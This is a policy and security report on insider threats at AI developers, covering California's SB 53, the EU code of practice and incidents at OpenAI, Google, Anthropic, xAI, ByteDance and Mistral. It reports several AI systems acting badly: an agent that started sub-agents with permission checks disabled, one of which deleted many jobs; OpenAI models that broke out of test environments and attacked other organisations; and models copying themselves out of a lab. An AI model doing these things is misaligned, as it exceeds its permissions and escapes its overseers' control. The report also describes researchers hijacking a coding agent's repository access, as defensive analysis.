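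SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish, but it does not require any particular control, such as a second approval. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and developers may not make materially false statements about their compliance. A lab that promises two people will approve every copy of its weights, then lets an executive skip the second approval, has probably broken the law. A lab that mentions multi-party approval only as an example has promised much less, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

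The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they send documents to an outside research group. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, which could help an employee who notices that an executive is misusing a model.

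The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders.

An appendix to the code lists suitable measures:

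- background checks on staff who have access to unreleased weights or could reasonably get it
- a register of the devices and places where the weights are stored
- multi-factor authentication, with a review of who has access at least every six months
- limits on the number of people with direct access to the weights
- restricted entry to data centres, with inspections for intruders.

A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The code also counts a model that copies itself out of the lab as an insider threat. The four headings in OpenAI's table follow the appendix almost word for word, which suggests the company wrote the table mainly to show compliance.

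It isn't obvious how Anthropic's exclusion fits with a code that calls for companies to plan for insiders. The company could argue that its controls keep most staff from reaching the weights. A regulator could reply that the plan should also cover the people who have access. The code does not specify how much of the insider threat a company may leave out.

In September 2026 the White House added an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Executive orders mainly direct federal agencies, so California's act and the EU's rules probably still bind private labs more firmly. Both the act and the rules focus on model weights and do much less to protect conversations in meeting rooms, which became a problem at OpenAI the same month.

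### The recorder behind the television

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent. The following account is the government's and comes mostly from the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

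On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The room had no camera at the time, but ABC News reported that other cameras had recorded Alfozan nearby about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The complaint alleges that he went in on 5 October and looked behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in a different room, and security staff found his wallet, identity card and a similar recorder in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

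Prosecutors also allege that he used a workplace productivity tool beforehand to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Bot Mutiny adds that the complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recording device. Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing cited by Reuters in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He was also in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company.

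The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with a recording. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and Bot Mutiny reports that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. OpenAI dismissed him and told ABC News that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan was able to walk into the room without authority to use it. OpenAI may have left the room accessible to him on 5 October to see who came back for the recorder, but that would not explain how someone without authority planted it a week earlier. A badge reader that admitted only people on the room's list would have made unauthorized entry harder and recorded who went in.

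Sweeps for listening devices also help if they are frequent. With a sweep every 30 days, a recorder would run for 15 days on average before being found, but OpenAI's staff found this one after about two.

The AI tool is harder to restrict, because most employees have an honest reason to look up a meeting room's capacity. Blocking such questions would frustrate staff and stop very few spies. But few engineers need executives' travel plans, and the tool could have refused those requests if it had used separate permissions for each kind of document. Its records later gave investigators, apparently, much of their evidence about planning. Researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* also thought the case showed a need for tighter limits on what employees can access.

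### A repository that most engineers could read

Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company said staff had raised security concerns, including with top executives and the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said foreign governments and other outsiders could get sensitive information fairly easily.

Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which the company kept in a single shared repository, or monorepo. According to the five, anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Staff also worried about research notes on GitHub and on the messaging service Slack.

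OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Those restrictions would have limited how much a thief could take, but OpenAI did not dispute in its reply that many engineers could read code they did not need.

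An outside test had already shown how an attacker could exploit this. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in less than 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had connected a coding agent to the repository, so the researchers could use the agent's access. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

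The researchers got in through the agent's standing connection to the repository. Limiting the agent to the files for its current task would have reduced the possible damage.

### Google and other cases

The most fully documented case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose colleague scanned his badge while he was in China. The 2024 indictment describes a missed opportunity to uncover the full theft. In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded confidential files to a personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the more than 500 other files he had uploaded since 2022.

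Google apparently believed Ding's explanation. It searched his older network activity only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. An investigator who finds one suspicious upload should look for earlier ones before accepting an explanation. Ding's seven convictions for stealing trade secrets still stand while he appeals.

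Anthropic's best-documented insider incident involved contractors. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

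A separate mistake on the same platforms lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. It let about 50,000 contract workers use Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from logging which conversations they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. If the logging had been independent of the filters, somebody might have noticed within days that the filters were off.

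*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot be sure because the company was not monitoring either the employee's use of AI or the additional agents.

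xAI had a case of tampering in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The company said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization, and that the change had got around its normal code review. It promised a new check so that employees could no longer alter the instructions without review.

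In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting a research project's training runs. It denied reports that the sabotage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, but later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. Limits on outbound data would not have helped, because the intern didn't need to take anything out.

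Model weights have leaked through a customer as well. In January 2024, an unreleased model from the French lab Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. The file carried a watermark that could help trace it, but Mistral couldn't get the weights back.

The table leaves out the ByteDance case, because the company has said little about how it caught the intern.

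| Case | Asset | Access held | Control that failed or worked | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential AI technology | Ding's normal access for his job | Leak detection missed uploads for about a year, then caught one | Google learned of his start-up and searched old logs |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's early access | Nothing stopped the copying; the watermark could help to trace it | The file appeared online |
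| xAI, 2025 | Grok's instructions | Ability to change them | Someone got around code review | Users noticed strange answers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of unreleased models | Contractors' accounts | A flaw exposed a key; the company cut off access within 90 minutes | An outside tip |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Jobs on a sensitive cluster | An employee's AI agents | Permission checks were off and nobody was monitoring | The jobs disappeared |
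| OpenAI, 2026 | Shared code | Employee accounts that researchers took over | The accounts and a connected agent opened the repository | The researchers reported it |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Executives' conversations | A staff job, but no authority to use the room | No camera at first; a new one recorded a return visit | Staff found the recorder |

In four of the seven cases, the first sign came from outside the company: a file online, puzzled users, a tip or a researcher's report. Routine monitoring did not uncover any of them by itself, though Google's system gave a warning. The sample is too small and too skewed to show how well monitoring works in general. Labs have little reason to announce thefts they stopped quietly, and thefts that no one has noticed cannot be included.

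The cases suggest that assets other than weights are also worth guarding. Only Mistral lost weights, and those were from an older model. In the other cases, people took or gained access to confidential documents, code and conversations, or misused the models and the machines that run them. The labs' lists and the laws cover these risks least.

### Speed against security

Some of the employees who warned OpenAI told Reuters that its security had weaknesses because management seemed to care more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

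Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to emails seen by The New York Times and reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra precautions followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

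Competition can give a lab a reason to improve security, because a lab that loses its secrets may also lose its lead. That reason is weaker when the lead is smaller. In a hypothetical case, better insider controls would delay a lab by three weeks, and a theft would wipe out its whole lead. If the lab is 20 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, the controls must reduce the chance of a theft by more than 15 percentage points to be worth the delay. If it is only five weeks ahead, they must reduce it by more than 60 points.

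That calculation also includes only the lab's own losses. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on other people, so even a lab that weighs its commercial risks perfectly will spend too little on security.

OpenAI responded that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection from insiders, criminals and states. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would join a new security effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

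Anthropic points to a drive in April in which it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. The drive took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic describes such choices as putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

These large commitments of skilled staff show that labs can give up some speed, so DePue's claim is too strong as a general rule. But the timing partly supports the critics. OpenAI moved its engineers after its models had attacked other companies. Anthropic acted before its own models' break-ins came to light, but after it had built a model that it thought well-funded attackers would want to steal. Its reassignments were also temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

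A lab would give up less by slowing down if its rivals had to do the same. Google DeepMind's framework similarly says that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole field adopts them. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said it had hoped to work with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve alone, and that not all of those hopes had come true. It has since called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

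A law could require every large developer to get two approvals before anyone copies its model weights, so that none would fall behind its rivals by doing so. SB 53 instead lets each company write its own rules, so a lab that promises strict controls takes on a legal risk that a rival that makes vaguer promises avoids.
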